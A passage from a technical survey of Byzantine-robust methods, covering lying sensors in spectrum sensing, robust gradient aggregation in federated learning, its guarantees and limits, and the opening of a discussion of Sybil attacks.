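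Honest sensors can disagree because they are in different places. A wireless microphone may reach only the few radios near it, and those radios will then contradict the majority elsewhere, which correctly reports no signal. *Reputation Aware Collaborative Spectrum Sensing* points out that existing ways of detecting liars don't work for such short-range transmitters. Excluding a sensor also does little good if it can return under a new identity.

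*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (Kallas, 2025) simulated this kind of defence with 100 sensors, 46 of them Byzantine. The sensors' own decisions were right 80% of the time, and the window was four periods. When the attackers flipped every bit, a majority vote was wrong 27.5% of the time. Excluding sensors that disagreed too often reduced this to 19.8% at the best threshold. At the strictest threshold, which removed any sensor that disagreed even once, the defence did not reduce the error. When the attackers flipped only 60% of their bits, the error was about 0.16% with or without the defence.

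Counting disagreements gives each one equal weight, although disagreeing with a 51–49 vote is much weaker evidence of lying than disagreeing with a 75–25 vote. Kallas also tested a "soft" score, which measures how confident the centre can be about what a sensor observed, given all the sensors' reports. Excluding the sensors with the lowest scores cut the error to 13.8%. The centre must know the fraction of attackers and how often they flip their bits to calculate the score.

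Kallas also describes a defence against attackers who lie only until they come under suspicion. The defence gives a sensor a penalty point each time its suspicion level gets too high, and bars the sensor permanently after enough points. It worked well in simulations with up to three attackers, but it can permanently bar an honest sensor that had a temporary fault.

### Weighting reports instead of discarding them

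Excluding a lying sensor discards any information in its reports. If the fusion centre knows how the sensor lies, it can correct for the lies instead.

Let $r_i$ be the bit that sensor $i$ reports. If the sensors' errors are independent given the state of the channel, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a signal is present ($H_1$) rather than absent ($H_0$):

$$\log\frac{P(H_1\mid r_1,\ldots,r_N)}{P(H_0\mid r_1,\ldots,r_N)} = \log\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_0)} + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{P(r_i\mid H_1)}{P(r_i\mid H_0)} .$$

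The first term on the right is the centre's prior belief, and each report adds one term to the sum. Under the Chair–Varshney rule, the centre minimises its error rate by declaring a signal when the total is positive.

Suppose sensor $i$ makes a wrong decision with probability $\varepsilon$, whether or not there is a signal, and then flips its bit with probability $p_i$. Its report is wrong if it erred and left the bit alone, or was right and flipped it:

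$$\delta_i=\varepsilon(1-p_i)+(1-\varepsilon)p_i .$$

A report of 1 then adds the weight $w_i$ to the total and a report of 0 subtracts it, where

$$w_i=\log\frac{1-\delta_i}{\delta_i} .$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, an honest sensor has weight $\log 9$, or about 2.2. A sensor that flips every bit has $\delta_i=0.9$ and weight $-2.2$, so its 0 is as strong evidence of a signal as an honest sensor's 1. A sensor that flips half its bits has weight zero.

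If three of five such sensors always flip their bits, and the two honest ones report 1 while the three liars report 0, a majority vote finds no signal. But if the centre knows which sensors are lying, it can reverse their reports and count all five as evidence of a signal. On a channel that is busy half the time, the odds that a signal is present are then $9^5$, or 59,049, to 1. The centre's error rate is about 0.9%, the same as with five honest sensors.

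This doesn't contradict the one-half limit for blinding a centre that receives one-bit reports, because that limit assumes the centre can't tell the sensors apart. The centre must therefore give every report the same weight, which is zero if half the sensors flip every bit.

### Learning who flips

The centre rarely knows the flipping probabilities in advance, but it can estimate them from the record. Nadendla and colleagues describe work by Soltanmohammadi and colleagues that does this with *expectation-maximisation*, a standard method for estimating quantities that depend on something unobserved, in this case whether the channel was busy. The centre starts by guessing each sensor's error rate and uses the guesses to calculate the probability that the channel was busy in each period. It then uses those probabilities to improve its estimates of the error rates, and repeats both steps until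 the estimates barely change.

However, the record may fit two opposite explanations equally well. Suppose 12 sensors usually agree with each other and the other eight usually report the reverse. The eight may be flipping their bits, or the 12 may be. If the channel is busy half the time, more data of the same kind cannot distinguish the two explanations. The centre can learn when the channel changed state, but not whether it was busy or idle at any given time.

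The centre can decide which sensors are lying by assuming that liars are a minority, or by using what it knows about the channel. If the channel is busy only 30% of the time, an honest sensor with a 10% error rate reports a signal in 34% of periods, and one that flips every bit reports a signal in 66%. *Optimum Fusion of Possibly Corrupted Reports for Distributed Detection in Multi-Sensor Networks* (2015) describes an earlier scheme that compares each sensor's behaviour with that expected of an honest sensor. The scheme works even against a Byzantine majority but needs a very long observation window. *A Message Passing Approach for Decision Fusion in Adversarial Multi-Sensor Networks* (2017) adds that it fails when Byzantine and honest reports have the same statistics. This happens when the channel is busy exactly half the time, since both kinds of sensor then report a signal in half of all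 periods.

### Trusted reference sensors

A single sensor that the centre knows to be honest can also settle the question. If it has the usual 10% error rate, another honest sensor agrees with it 82% of the time: both are right in 81% of periods and both are wrong in 1%. A sensor that flips every bit agrees with it only 18% of the time. More generally, if a sensor agrees with the reference in a fraction $A$ of periods, the centre can estimate that sensor's error rate as

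$$\delta_i=\frac{1-\varepsilon-A}{1-2\varepsilon} .$$

This calculation doesn't use the majority's decision, so it works even if most of the other sensors are lying. The reference sensor doesn't have to be very accurate. On its own it would be wrong in 10% of periods, but it lets the centre use all the other sensors, including the lying ones.

The centre needs a good reason to trust the reference, such as secure hardware or physical control, and the reference must be able to receive the same signal as the sensors it checks. An attacker can still behave honestly during the comparison and start lying later. It can also lie until the centre learns to invert its reports, then mislead the centre by telling the truth.

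Kallas describes a proposal that also uses a trusted node, this time against attackers who imitate the licensed transmitter. A "helper node" close to the real transmitter learns to recognise its signal from the way the signal travels through the surroundings, then helps the unlicensed radios distinguish it from imitations. The proposal meets the requirement in US rules for shared spectrum that the licensed transmitter not have to change.

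### Choosing a rule when the attackers can adapt

Weighting gives attackers a reason to change tactics. A sensor that flips every bit pushes the centre towards the wrong answer, but once the centre identifies that sensor, it can reverse the flips and use the reports. If the sensor instead flips half its bits at random, its reports are useless even after the centre identifies it, but they no longer push the centre towards the wrong answer.

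Kallas models this choice as a *zero-sum game*, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The attackers act as a single player and choose a flipping probability $p$. The centre can't observe $p$, so it chooses a value to assume in its fusion rule. The payoff is the centre's error rate, which the attackers try to raise and the centre tries to lower. At an *equilibrium*, neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

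The centre decides on all $T$ periods together. For each possible history of the channel, it counts the number of periods $m_i$ in which sensor $i$'s reports match that history. If each sensor is independently Byzantine with probability $\alpha$ and every history is equally likely beforehand, the best rule picks the history that maximises

$$\prod_{i=1}^{N}\left[(1-\alpha)(1-\varepsilon)^{m_i}\varepsilon^{T-m_i}+\alpha(1-\delta)^{m_i}\delta^{T-m_i}\right].$$

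The first term in the brackets is the probability of the sensor's record if the sensor is honest, and the second is the probability if it is Byzantine. When $\delta$ is close to 1, a sensor that contradicts a history in every period is strong evidence for that history. The rule therefore uses liars' reports without first identifying the liars. When the centre knows the exact number of Byzantine sensors, it uses a similar formula that considers only groups of that size.

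Kallas simulated this game with 20 sensors that were each wrong 10% of the time. The error rates below are for attackers using their best strategy against each defence:

| Byzantine sensors | Window | Majority vote | Exclusion by disagreements | Exclusion by soft score | Game-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 6 | 4 periods | 1.7% | 0.2% | 0.06% | 0.04% |
| Exactly 9 | 4 periods | 27.9% | 18.6% | 12.5% | 5.5% |
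| Exactly 9 | 10 periods | 27.9% | 7.0% | 3.7% | 0.16% |
| Each sensor with probability 0.45 | 10 periods | 36.3% | 33.4% | 33.3% | 33.1% |

The game-based rule does best in every case, but it helps very little in the last row, where the liars may not be a minority. With $\alpha=0.45$, the chance that more than ten of the 20 sensors are Byzantine is 25%, and the chance of exactly ten is 16%. A centre that was wrong whenever liars had a majority, and half the time when there was a tie, would have an error rate of 33%. The simulated error rate was almost exactly this, so nearly all the remaining error seems to come from cases where at least half the sensors lie. In the third row, the centre knows that exactly nine sensors are lying, which reduces error far more than a better way of scoring them does.

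The attackers' best strategy also depends on how easily the centre can identify them. When each sensor is independently Byzantine, they should always flip every bit. With exactly nine liars, they should do the same if the window is four periods long, but if it is ten, they should choose at random between flipping every bit and flipping half, with about equal probability. With exactly six liars, Kallas reports that flipping half is best whatever the centre assumes, though in the simulations flipping 80% did slightly better against one of the centre's choices. That difference is small enough to be noise.

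A longer window helps the centre but makes the calculation harder, because the number of possible histories grows from 1,024 for ten periods to more than a billion for 30. Kallas therefore also tested *message passing*, an approximate method that repeatedly uses estimates of the channel's state to update estimates of each sensor's honesty, and vice versa. With 20 sensors and ten periods, it ran about 17 times faster than the exact rule and was nearly as accurate. With 30 periods on a channel that tended to stay in the same state, it almost cancelled the effect of up to nine sensors that flipped every bit.

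All of Kallas's error rates come from simulations that match the fusion rule's assumptions: the sensors' errors are independent, the centre knows their error rate, and the liars flip bits independently with a single fixed probability. The attackers could choose that probability from only six values between 0.5 and 1. They couldn't coordinate their reports or build up a good record before lying, so the equilibria don't show how the rule would perform against attackers who did. The thesis is dated 2025, but *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Optimum Decision Fusion in the Presence of Byzantines* covered the same game in 2015.

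### Networks without a centre

Radios that average their neighbours' values have no centre to keep records or set weights. In the networks that Kailkhura and colleagues study, radio $i$ starts with its own energy measurement $x_i(0)$ and updates it in each round:

$$x_i(k+1)=x_i(k)+\frac{\gamma}{w_i}\sum_{j}\left(x_j(k)-x_i(k)\right),$$

where the sum covers its neighbours, $\gamma$ sets the step size and $w_i$ is the radio's weight. A radio with a large weight moves only slightly towards its neighbours, while they move towards it. The network eventually settles on $\sum_i w_i x_i(0)/\sum_i w_i$.

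Each radio applies its own weight, so an attacker can easily gain influence by using a large one. If an honest radio has value 0 and weight 1, and an attacker has value 10 and weight 9, they settle on 9 instead of the 5 that equal weights would give.

In each round, one earlier defence drops the neighbour's value furthest from the local average. It can handle only one Byzantine radio, and it discards an honest value when no radio is Byzantine. Other schemes gradually reduce the influence of neighbours that deviate too much.

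Kailkhura and colleagues argue for learning the weights instead, because data from a known attacker may still be useful. They propose using expectation-maximisation to estimate how each radio's data behave, and derive formulas for the best weights. For measurements with bell-curve noise, the log-likelihood weight is the amount by which a signal changes a radio's average reading, divided by the variance of that reading. A noisy radio should therefore get little weight, and one whose readings don't change with the signal should get none. To learn these weights, the radios need a reasonably accurate statistical model of both honest and false data.

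Kallas tested a simpler defence against an attacker who corrupts some radios' measurements but doesn't control the radios. Before averaging starts, each radio discards its own measurement if it is too far from zero. In one example, unaltered measurements average $-2.5$ when there is no signal and $+2.5$ when there is one. If there is no signal and the attacker changes two of 20 measurements to $+27$, the average becomes about $+0.45$ and the network wrongly declares a signal. A cutoff of 25 removes both false values.

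An attacker who expects a cutoff will use smaller values, so Kallas modelled this contest as a game too. The simulated network had 20 radios, with honest measurements averaging $-1$ or $+1$ and a standard deviation of 1. The attacker corrupted each measurement with probability 0.1. Without a cutoff, an attacker free to choose any value could cause an error whenever at least one measurement was corrupt, which is about 88% of the time. With the cutoff, the error rate at equilibrium was 1.8%. When the probability of corruption rose to 0.2, these rates were 99% and 11%. The defence relies on each radio discarding its own bad measurement, which a Byzantine radio would not do.

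## How do Byzantine workers corrupt a shared model, and what does robust aggregation guarantee?

Many workers can train one model together by averaging their proposed changes to it in each round. A single dishonest worker can steer the model by proposing an extreme change, just as one extreme reading can steer a network that averages raw measurements. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits how far extreme values can move the result. How well this works depends on how many workers are dishonest and how much the honest workers' proposed changes differ.

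### Training by averaging gradients

A model's behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called its parameters. A *loss* function measures how badly the model fits the data. In distributed gradient descent, a server sends the current parameters $w$ to $n$ workers. Each worker uses its own data to compute a gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. The server averages the gradients into $g$ and takes a small step in the opposite direction, from $w$ to $w-\gamma g$, where $\gamma$ is the step size. Workers usually compute each gradient from a small random batch of their data, so the gradients are noisy.

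Federated learning works the same way, but the workers own the data. *Robust and Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Learning* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a hospital with too few lung-cancer scans to train a good detector, so it trains one jointly with other hospitals without sharing its images.

One worker can set the average gradient to any value. *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (Yang, Gang and Bajwa, 2019) shows that if there are $n$ workers and the honest gradients add up to $s$, an attacker who wants the average to be $g'$ sends $ng'-s$. Suppose five honest workers send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 and 0.8 for one parameter, which add up to 4.8. A sixth worker who wants an average of $-2$ sends $6\times(-2)-4.8=-16.8$. The server then raises a parameter that all the honest workers would lower. A rough guess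 of the honest sum is enough to reverse the direction of the update.

A server that owns the data can guard against wrong answers by giving the same task to several workers and comparing their results. If at most $q$ workers return wrong answers, $2q+1$ copies of each task guarantee a correct majority but require $2q+1$ times the computation. *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy, 2022) reduces this computation by giving each task to a different group of workers. Seven workers form 35 groups of three, so there are 35 tasks, and any two workers share five of them. An honest worker can disagree with at most $q$ others, so the server flags any worker that disagrees with more. This doesn't work in federated learning, where the server can't give one worker's data, such as a hospital's scans, to another, so it has to judge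 the workers' gradients by comparing them with each other.

### The median, the trimmed mean and Krum

Three rules have been standard since 2017 and 2018. Below, $b$ is the largest number of Byzantine workers the server plans for.

The *coordinate-wise median* takes the median of the workers' values for each parameter. The *trimmed mean* drops the $b$ largest and $b$ smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest. Because both rules treat each parameter separately, they can produce a combination of values that no worker sent. For example, the coordinate-wise median of $(1,1,0)$, $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$ is $(1,1,1)$.

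*Krum* selects one worker's entire gradient. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed it in *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), which also proved that no fixed weighted average can withstand even one Byzantine worker. Krum gives each gradient $g_i$ the score

$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in N_i}\lVert g_i-g_j\rVert^2 ,$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-b-2$ other gradients closest to $g_i$. The server uses the gradient with the lowest score, which is the one in the most crowded neighbourhood. *Multi-Krum* averages the $m$ gradients with the lowest scores.

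If two attackers join the five honest workers and each sends $-10$, the mean of the seven values is $-2.17$. In order, the values are $-10$, $-10$, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, so the median is 0.9. Trimming two from each end leaves 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, whose mean is also 0.9. Krum scores each value by summing its squared distances to the three nearest others, then selects a value with the lowest score. Each 1.0 scores 0.02, because its nearest values are the other 1.0, the 0.9 and the 1.1. The 0.9 scores 0.03, the 1.1 scores 0.06, the 0.8 scores 0.09 and each $-10$ scores about 235, so Krum selects 1.0. Multi-Krum with $m=5$ returns 0.96, the average of the honest values.

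Krum requires $n\ge 2b+3$ workers, usually written $n\ge 2f+3$ because Blanchard and colleagues call the number of attackers $f$. With fewer workers, attackers can get a bad value selected by sending values close to each other. If three honest workers send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 while two attackers send $-10$, Krum scores each value by the distance to its single nearest neighbour. The attackers' values are at distance zero from each other, so Krum selects $-10$. The median of the same five values is 0.9.

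Another weakness of Krum is that it can miss a large error in a single parameter when a model has many. Suppose there are a million parameters and the honest values for each one vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.01. The squared distance between two honest gradients is then about 200. An attacker who sends the honest average, but with an error of 9 in one parameter, is at a squared distance of about 181 from each honest gradient. Krum therefore ranks this gradient above an honest one, even though one value is off by 900 standard deviations. Konstantinidis and colleagues describe a defense called Bulyan, which first picks a set of gradients with a rule such as Krum and then trims each parameter separately. It works only if attackers make up no more than about a quarter of the workers.

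In another approach, signSGD, each worker acts as a one-bit sensor, sending only the sign of each gradient value, and the server takes a majority vote. In the example, the vote is five to two for a positive gradient, however large the attackers' false values are.

### Attacks that hide inside honest variation

A value of $-10$ among values near 1 is easy to reject, but *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that attackers can do serious damage with values that an honest worker might have sent. The attackers use gradients from their own data to estimate the average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the honest values for each parameter. They all send $\mu-z\sigma$, where $z$ is small enough that many honest values lie further from $\mu$.

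Suppose ten of 50 workers are attackers, and the honest workers' values for one parameter follow a bell curve with $\mu=0.1$ and $\sigma=1$. Noise often exceeds the signal this way when batches are small. About 16 of the 40 honest values fall below $-0.15$, a quarter of a standard deviation under the average. If the attackers all send $-0.15$, their values take places 17 to 26 in the sorted list, so the median is $-0.15$ and the parameter moves the wrong way. Noise alone also sends the median the wrong way in some rounds, but those errors tend to cancel over time, while the attackers push in the same direction every round and can do so for every parameter.

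The attackers give up little by hiding. If they sent minus a million instead, the median would fall to about $-0.22$, only slightly lower.

Krum does worse. For each parameter, the squared difference between two honest values averages $2\sigma^2$, while the squared difference between an honest value and the attackers' value averages $(1+z^2)\sigma^2$. Over many parameters these averages determine the total distance, so if $z$ is below 1, the attackers' gradient is closer to the honest gradients than they are to each other. The attackers' gradients are also identical, so the distance between them is zero. Krum then selects the attackers' gradient and discards all the honest ones.

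Baruch and colleagues reported in 2019 that corrupting 20% of the workers was enough to cut a model's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, by 50%. The same method planted backdoors in models for CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, without hurting their accuracy on ordinary images. These results apply to the defences of that time, but researchers still use the attack as a standard test.

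### Averaging each worker's gradients over time

The attack relies on noise, which changes from round to round. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed a way to reduce it in *Learning from History* (2021). Instead of its latest gradient $g_i^t$, each honest worker sends a running average called local momentum:

$$m_i^t=\beta m_i^{t-1}+(1-\beta)g_i^t .$$

With $\beta=0.9$, each new gradient makes up a tenth of the running average, and older ones gradually fade. If the noise is independent between rounds and the model changes slowly, the standard deviation of the running average settles at $\sqrt{(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)} \approx 0.23$ times that of a single gradient. In the example with 50 workers, attackers who stay a quarter of a standard deviation below the average can now send about 0.04. The median is still too low, but it is positive, so the parameter moves the right way.

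Momentum doesn't make honest workers agree when their data differ. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) separated the effect of differing data from that of small batches by training a small network on MNIST with 17 honest workers and no attackers. When the workers had similar data but used a single image per gradient, robust rules without momentum did much worse than plain averaging, and momentum closed most of the gap. With very different data and 64 images per gradient, the gap remained because momentum made almost no difference. With four attackers, very different data and a single image per gradient, momentum helped against all three attacks tested, including *A Little Is Enough*, but no robust rule matched an average over only the honest workers.

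A worker must take part in many rounds to build up a running average of its gradients, so a phone that joins once can send only one noisy gradient.

### What a robust rule promises

Early proofs covered one rule at a time. Many now use a common standard from *Fixing by Mixing* (2023), by Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues. Let $x_1,\ldots,x_n$ be what the workers send, $\mathcal{H}$ the set of $n-b$ honest workers and $\bar{x}_{\mathcal{H}}$ their average. A rule $A$ is *$(b,\kappa)$-robust* if, whatever the workers send and whichever $n-b$ of them are honest,

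$$\lVert A(x_1,\ldots,x_n)-\bar{x}_{\mathcal{H}}\rVert^2\le \frac{\kappa}{n-b}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{H}}\lVert x_i-\bar{x}_{\mathcal{H}}\rVert^2 .$$

The left side is the squared error. The right side is $\kappa$ times the honest workers' spread, meaning their average squared distance from their own average. In the example with seven workers, the honest average is 0.96 and the spread is 0.0104. The median's squared error is 0.0036, about a third of the spread. The mean's squared error is 9.8, more than 900 times the spread. It grows without limit as the attackers send larger numbers, so no value of $\kappa$ works for the mean.

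The guarantee depends on how closely the honest workers agree. A robust rule returns their value exactly if they all send the same one, but its result may be far off if their values are far apart.

No rule can make $\kappa$ smaller than $b/(n-2b)$. For example, suppose that five of seven workers send 0, two send 1, and the rule must withstand two attackers. If the two workers that sent 1 are the attackers, the honest values have zero spread, so a robust rule has to return 0. But the attackers may instead be among the workers that sent 0. The honest values are then 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, with an average of 0.4 and a spread of 0.24. The server receives the same seven numbers in both cases, so it has to return 0 here too. The squared error is then 0.16, which is two-thirds of the spread, and $b/(n-2b)$ is also $2/3$.

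Practitioners often prefer Multi-Krum to Krum, but for years nobody had proved that it met this standard. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, supplied a proof. They define a rule's robustness coefficient as the smallest $\kappa$ for which the promise holds, and calculate limits on it. Their version of Krum counts one more neighbour than the original, which lets it work whenever $n>2b$. For 100 workers and at most ten attackers, their formulas give the figures for Krum and Multi-Krum below:

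| Rule | The coefficient is at least | The coefficient is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1.2 | 6.6 |
| Multi-Krum, averaging 90 gradients | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Any robust rule | 0.125 | no general limit |

The two ranges overlap, so these figures don't prove that Multi-Krum is better in this case, though its guarantee is stronger. Krum's lower limit stays close to 1 even when attackers are very rare, because a single worker's gradient can be far from the average across all workers.

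Neither rule has the best guarantee available. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) analyses a rule that pulls distant gradients towards a central estimate before averaging. Its results put the rule's coefficient below 0.4 for the same 100 workers, lower than any value possible for Multi-Krum.

### The error that differing data leave behind

Honest workers in federated learning disagree even without noise, because their data differ. Suppose five honest hospitals are training a model with one parameter $w$. The best fit is $w=0$ for three of the hospitals and $w=1$ for the other two. If each hospital's loss is $\tfrac12(w-a_i)^2$, where $a_i$ is its own best fit, the average loss is lowest at $w=0.4$.

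Two attackers now join and behave like hospitals whose data favour 0. Five workers send the gradient $w$ and two send $w-1$. The median is $w$, so the model settles at 0. If the attackers instead behave like hospitals whose data favour 1, the model settles at 1. So the two attackers decide which group of patients the model serves. An honest hospital could have sent any of the gradients they send, and they could get the same result by feeding false data to software that computes gradients correctly. Averaging over time doesn't help because the hospitals disagree the same way every round.

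To describe such disagreement, researchers use two constants, $G$ and $B$. Let $\nabla f_i$ be the gradient from all of worker $i$'s data and $\nabla f_{\mathcal{H}}$ the average over honest workers. At every value of the parameters,

$$\frac{1}{n-b}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{H}}\lVert\nabla f_i-\nabla f_{\mathcal{H}}\rVert^2\le G^2+B^2\lVert\nabla f_{\mathcal{H}}\rVert^2 .$$

$G$ measures the disagreement that remains when the honest workers' average gradient is zero, as it is at the best compromise, and $B$ measures the disagreement that grows with the size of the average gradient. In the hospital example, $G^2=0.24$ and $B=0$.

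Ruan and colleagues prove that after $T$ rounds of training with momentum, the squared size of the honest gradient, averaged over the rounds, is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{1-\kappa B^2}\left(\frac{\Delta_0+\sigma^2+\kappa\sigma^2}{\sqrt{T}}+\kappa G^2\right) ,$$

where $\Delta_0$ is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The first term in the brackets shrinks as training continues, but the second doesn't. Without momentum the brackets contain a third term, $\kappa\sigma^2$, which also never shrinks.

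Earlier work had proved similar upper limits for simpler cases, but left a gap between those limits and the error known to be unavoidable. Ruan and colleagues close this gap by constructing training problems, and rules with a given $\kappa$, for which the final error is of this order. Neither more training nor any step size or momentum setting that their analysis covers can remove this error, but a rule with a smaller $\kappa$ can reduce it. In the hospital example, the smallest possible $\kappa$ is $2/3$ and the second term is 0.16, the squared gradient of the honest workers' loss at $w=0$.

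For a neural network, the guarantee of a small gradient means only that the honest workers' loss has nearly levelled off, which can happen at a poor model as well as a good one. The guarantee also doesn't rule out a backdoor, because the honest workers' data may contain no example of the trigger.

### Why the breakdown point can fall below one half

The median of a set of reported numbers stays within the range of the honest ones as long as fewer than half of the reports come from attackers. Training can fail even then, because the updates must also move the model in a useful direction.

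Suppose a parameter matters only to some workers, such as the weight of a word that appears in the messages of two out of five honest phones. The best value is $w=0$. The two phones that use the word send the gradient $w$, and the other three send 0 because their data don't depend on the parameter. The average honest gradient is $0.4w$, which would bring the parameter steadily to 0. If two attackers also send 0, five of the seven gradients are 0, so any robust rule must return 0 and the parameter stays at its starting value, however far that is from the best value.

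Here $G=0$ and $B^2=1.5$. The squared error of a robust rule can be as large as $\kappa B^2$ times the squared average gradient. If $\kappa B^2$ reaches 1, the error can cancel the gradient entirely. Even the best possible rule, with $\kappa=b/(n-2b)$, stays below this point only if

$$\frac{b}{n}<\frac{1}{2+B^2} .$$

The limit for the phones is $1/3.5$, or two attackers in seven. The limit is one half only when $B=0$. Gaucher and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that no distributed algorithm can give a useful guarantee above the limit.

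$B$ can be large. For smooth, bowl-shaped losses, its largest possible value depends on the *condition number*, the ratio between the bowl's steepest and shallowest curvature. If the condition number is 100, $B^2$ may be as high as 198, and the guarantee then fails at one attacker in 200 workers. $B$ may be much smaller on real data, but a server without access to the data can't easily check.

Gaucher and colleagues also show that a robust rule's output can be treated as a gradient whose squared error is at most $\kappa G^2$ plus $\kappa B^2$ times the squared norm of the gradient. Existing results on training with inexact gradients therefore apply without a new proof for each kind of attack. One result is that ordinary gradient descent reaches the lowest possible final error, up to a constant factor.

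They also use this connection to design faster training methods. *Accelerated* methods need a number of rounds that grows with the square root of the condition number rather than with the condition number itself, but they tolerate less error. In the worst case, and ignoring constants, ordinary descent can withstand a share of attackers equal to 1 divided by the condition number, while the new accelerated method can withstand 1 divided by the condition number to the power 1.5. In tests on MNIST, the accelerated methods were faster than ordinary descent but failed with fewer attackers.

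### Robust aggregation at scale

The median takes little computation for a server with access to every gradient, because the server only has to find the middle value for each parameter. Krum compares every pair of workers, or about 70 million pairs per round for 11,850 workers. Robust aggregation takes even more computation when the gradients must be hidden from everyone, including the server, because they can reveal private training data.

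*GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) computes an approximate coordinate-wise median without a central server and without revealing any participant's values. For each parameter, the participants look for a number that about half their values fall below. Each participant compares their value with a proposed number and submits the result as an encrypted 1 or 0. Small committees check that each submission is a 1 or a 0 and add up the submissions, and the total determines the next proposed number. A dishonest participant can therefore change each total by at most one.

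The committees also add random noise to the totals to protect privacy. The usual alternative is for each participant to add noise to their own gradient before sending it, but this makes honest gradients vary more, so malicious ones are harder to detect. Touat and colleagues compared these approaches by simulating training on handwritten characters with 11,850 participants, 24% of them Byzantine. Under an attack designed to reverse the average gradient, and with the weakest of three privacy settings, adding noise to the totals gave 63% accuracy. Adding it to individual gradients gave 10% with the median and 16% with a more sophisticated filter.

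This privacy requires a lot of communication. With a million participants, 10% of them Byzantine, Touat and colleagues calculate that the busiest participant would send and receive about 2 terabytes to find the median of a single parameter. Producing the noise accounts for almost 90% of that traffic. The closest competing protocol would need far more, but even this one is far from practical for training a large model among a million phones, because traffic grows in proportion to the number of parameters. These figures come from a model of the protocol's traffic, not from a run with a million participants.

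Touat and colleagues also tested the rules without encryption or privacy noise, with 100 participants of whom 25 were Byzantine. The attackers knew the rule and saw every honest gradient. Under *A Little Is Enough*, the models reached these peak accuracies:

| Images and participants' data | Median | Trimmed mean | Covariance filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, similar data | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| MNIST, very different data | 84% | 76% | 98% |
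| CIFAR-10, similar data | 48% | 43% | 70% |
| CIFAR-10, very different data | 19% | 10% | 63% |

With "very different" MNIST data, about half the participants had at least three-quarters of their images from one digit. The median and the trimmed mean lost accuracy as participants' data became less alike, as the theory predicts. The covariance filter, which looks for unusual variation across many parameters at once, lost much less, which shows that much of the simpler rules' loss was avoidable. The filter's CIFAR-10 figures come from runs that stalled and that Touat and colleagues stopped early. The filter would also need a great deal of computation to work on encrypted gradients.

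### Honest minorities

Robust aggregation rules limit the influence of outliers, and an honest worker with unusual data looks like one. Gaucher and colleagues say that a server can't distinguish Byzantine workers from honest ones whose losses are unusual. A robust rule may therefore ignore the people whose data differ most from everyone else's, such as patients with a rare disease or speakers of a minority language. Including such people is often the reason for training on many participants' data.

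The median can discard useful information even when every worker is honest. If seven honest phones train a shared keyboard and only two of them use a certain word, the median gradient for that word's parameter is 0, so the model never learns the word. Ruan and colleagues describe this bias as unavoidable, citing a proof that every rule able to withstand $b$ attackers must distort the average of some sets of entirely honest reports.

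One reply is to choose a rule that discards less. Suppose ten honest workers train a model, seven send a gradient of 0, three send 1, and the server plans for one attacker. The average is 0.3. The median and Krum both return 0, so the three workers who sent 1 have no effect on the result. The trimmed mean drops one value from each end and returns 0.25, and Multi-Krum returns about 0.22 if it averages nine gradients.

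The server can also mix the gradients before it applies the rule. Allouah and colleagues' method replaces each gradient with the average of the $n-b$ gradients nearest to it, including itself. In this example, each 0 becomes $2/9$ and each 1 becomes $3/9$, so the median rises from 0 to about 0.22. Mixing brings honest gradients closer together, so a malicious gradient must be closer to them to pass as honest.

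Neither reply helps a minority of at most $b$ workers when everyone else agrees. If the server plans for two attackers and only two workers differ from the rest, a robust rule has to ignore them, because they might be the attackers. A server with its own trusted data could instead check whether an unusual gradient improves the model. But Ruan and colleagues point out that such data are often unavailable, and if the trusted set had no examples from the minority, the server would still wrongly ignore those workers.

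Using the plain average wouldn't protect minorities either, since one attacker could then ruin the model for everyone. The server can protect them better by setting $b$ no higher than necessary. Yang and colleagues note that $b$ is typically a crude upper limit, and every unnecessary increase allows the rule to ignore a larger honest group. A consortium of seven known hospitals may have good reason to plan for only one attacker. The operator of an app that anyone can join doesn't know how many workers belong to the same person, so it has to choose between a high $b$, which can make the rule ignore honest minorities, and a low one, which an attacker can exceed by registering more phones.

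## Why can one attacker pose as many participants, and what limits it?

The operator of an open app sees each phone only as a stream of messages, and one attacker can produce as many streams as a thousand people would. Every defence against Sybil attacks requires, for each extra identity, something that is hard to obtain many times, such as a document, a payment, computing time, attendance in person or a friend who will vouch for it.

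### The arithmetic of extra votes

If an attacker adds $s$ fake identities to $n$ honest ones, the fakes make up $s/(n+s)$ of the total. They reach one-third when $s=n/2$, which is enough to defeat Byzantine agreement with unsigned messages. They reach one-half when $s=n$, which is enough to defeat a median or a majority vote. Far fewer fakes can reverse a close vote. If honest voters split 520 to 480, 41 are enough.

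The relevant $n$ is the number of honest people who take part, which may be a small fraction of the membership. If a site has a million honest users and 1% of them vote on a given item, an attacker needs only 10,000 fake accounts to match their votes. Yu, Shi and colleagues argue in *DSybil* that this makes honest users much easier to outvote in recommenders than in most distributed systems.

### What one computer can learn about another

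Douceur considered computers that know each other only through messages on a shared network. The model favors the defender because every message arrives within a fixed time, nobody can jam the network, and the computers can use encryption that no attacker can break. With encryption, an identity can prove that it is the same one that sent an earlier message, because only its owner holds the secret key. But one owner can generate any number of keys, so having different keys doesn't prove that two identities belong to different owners.

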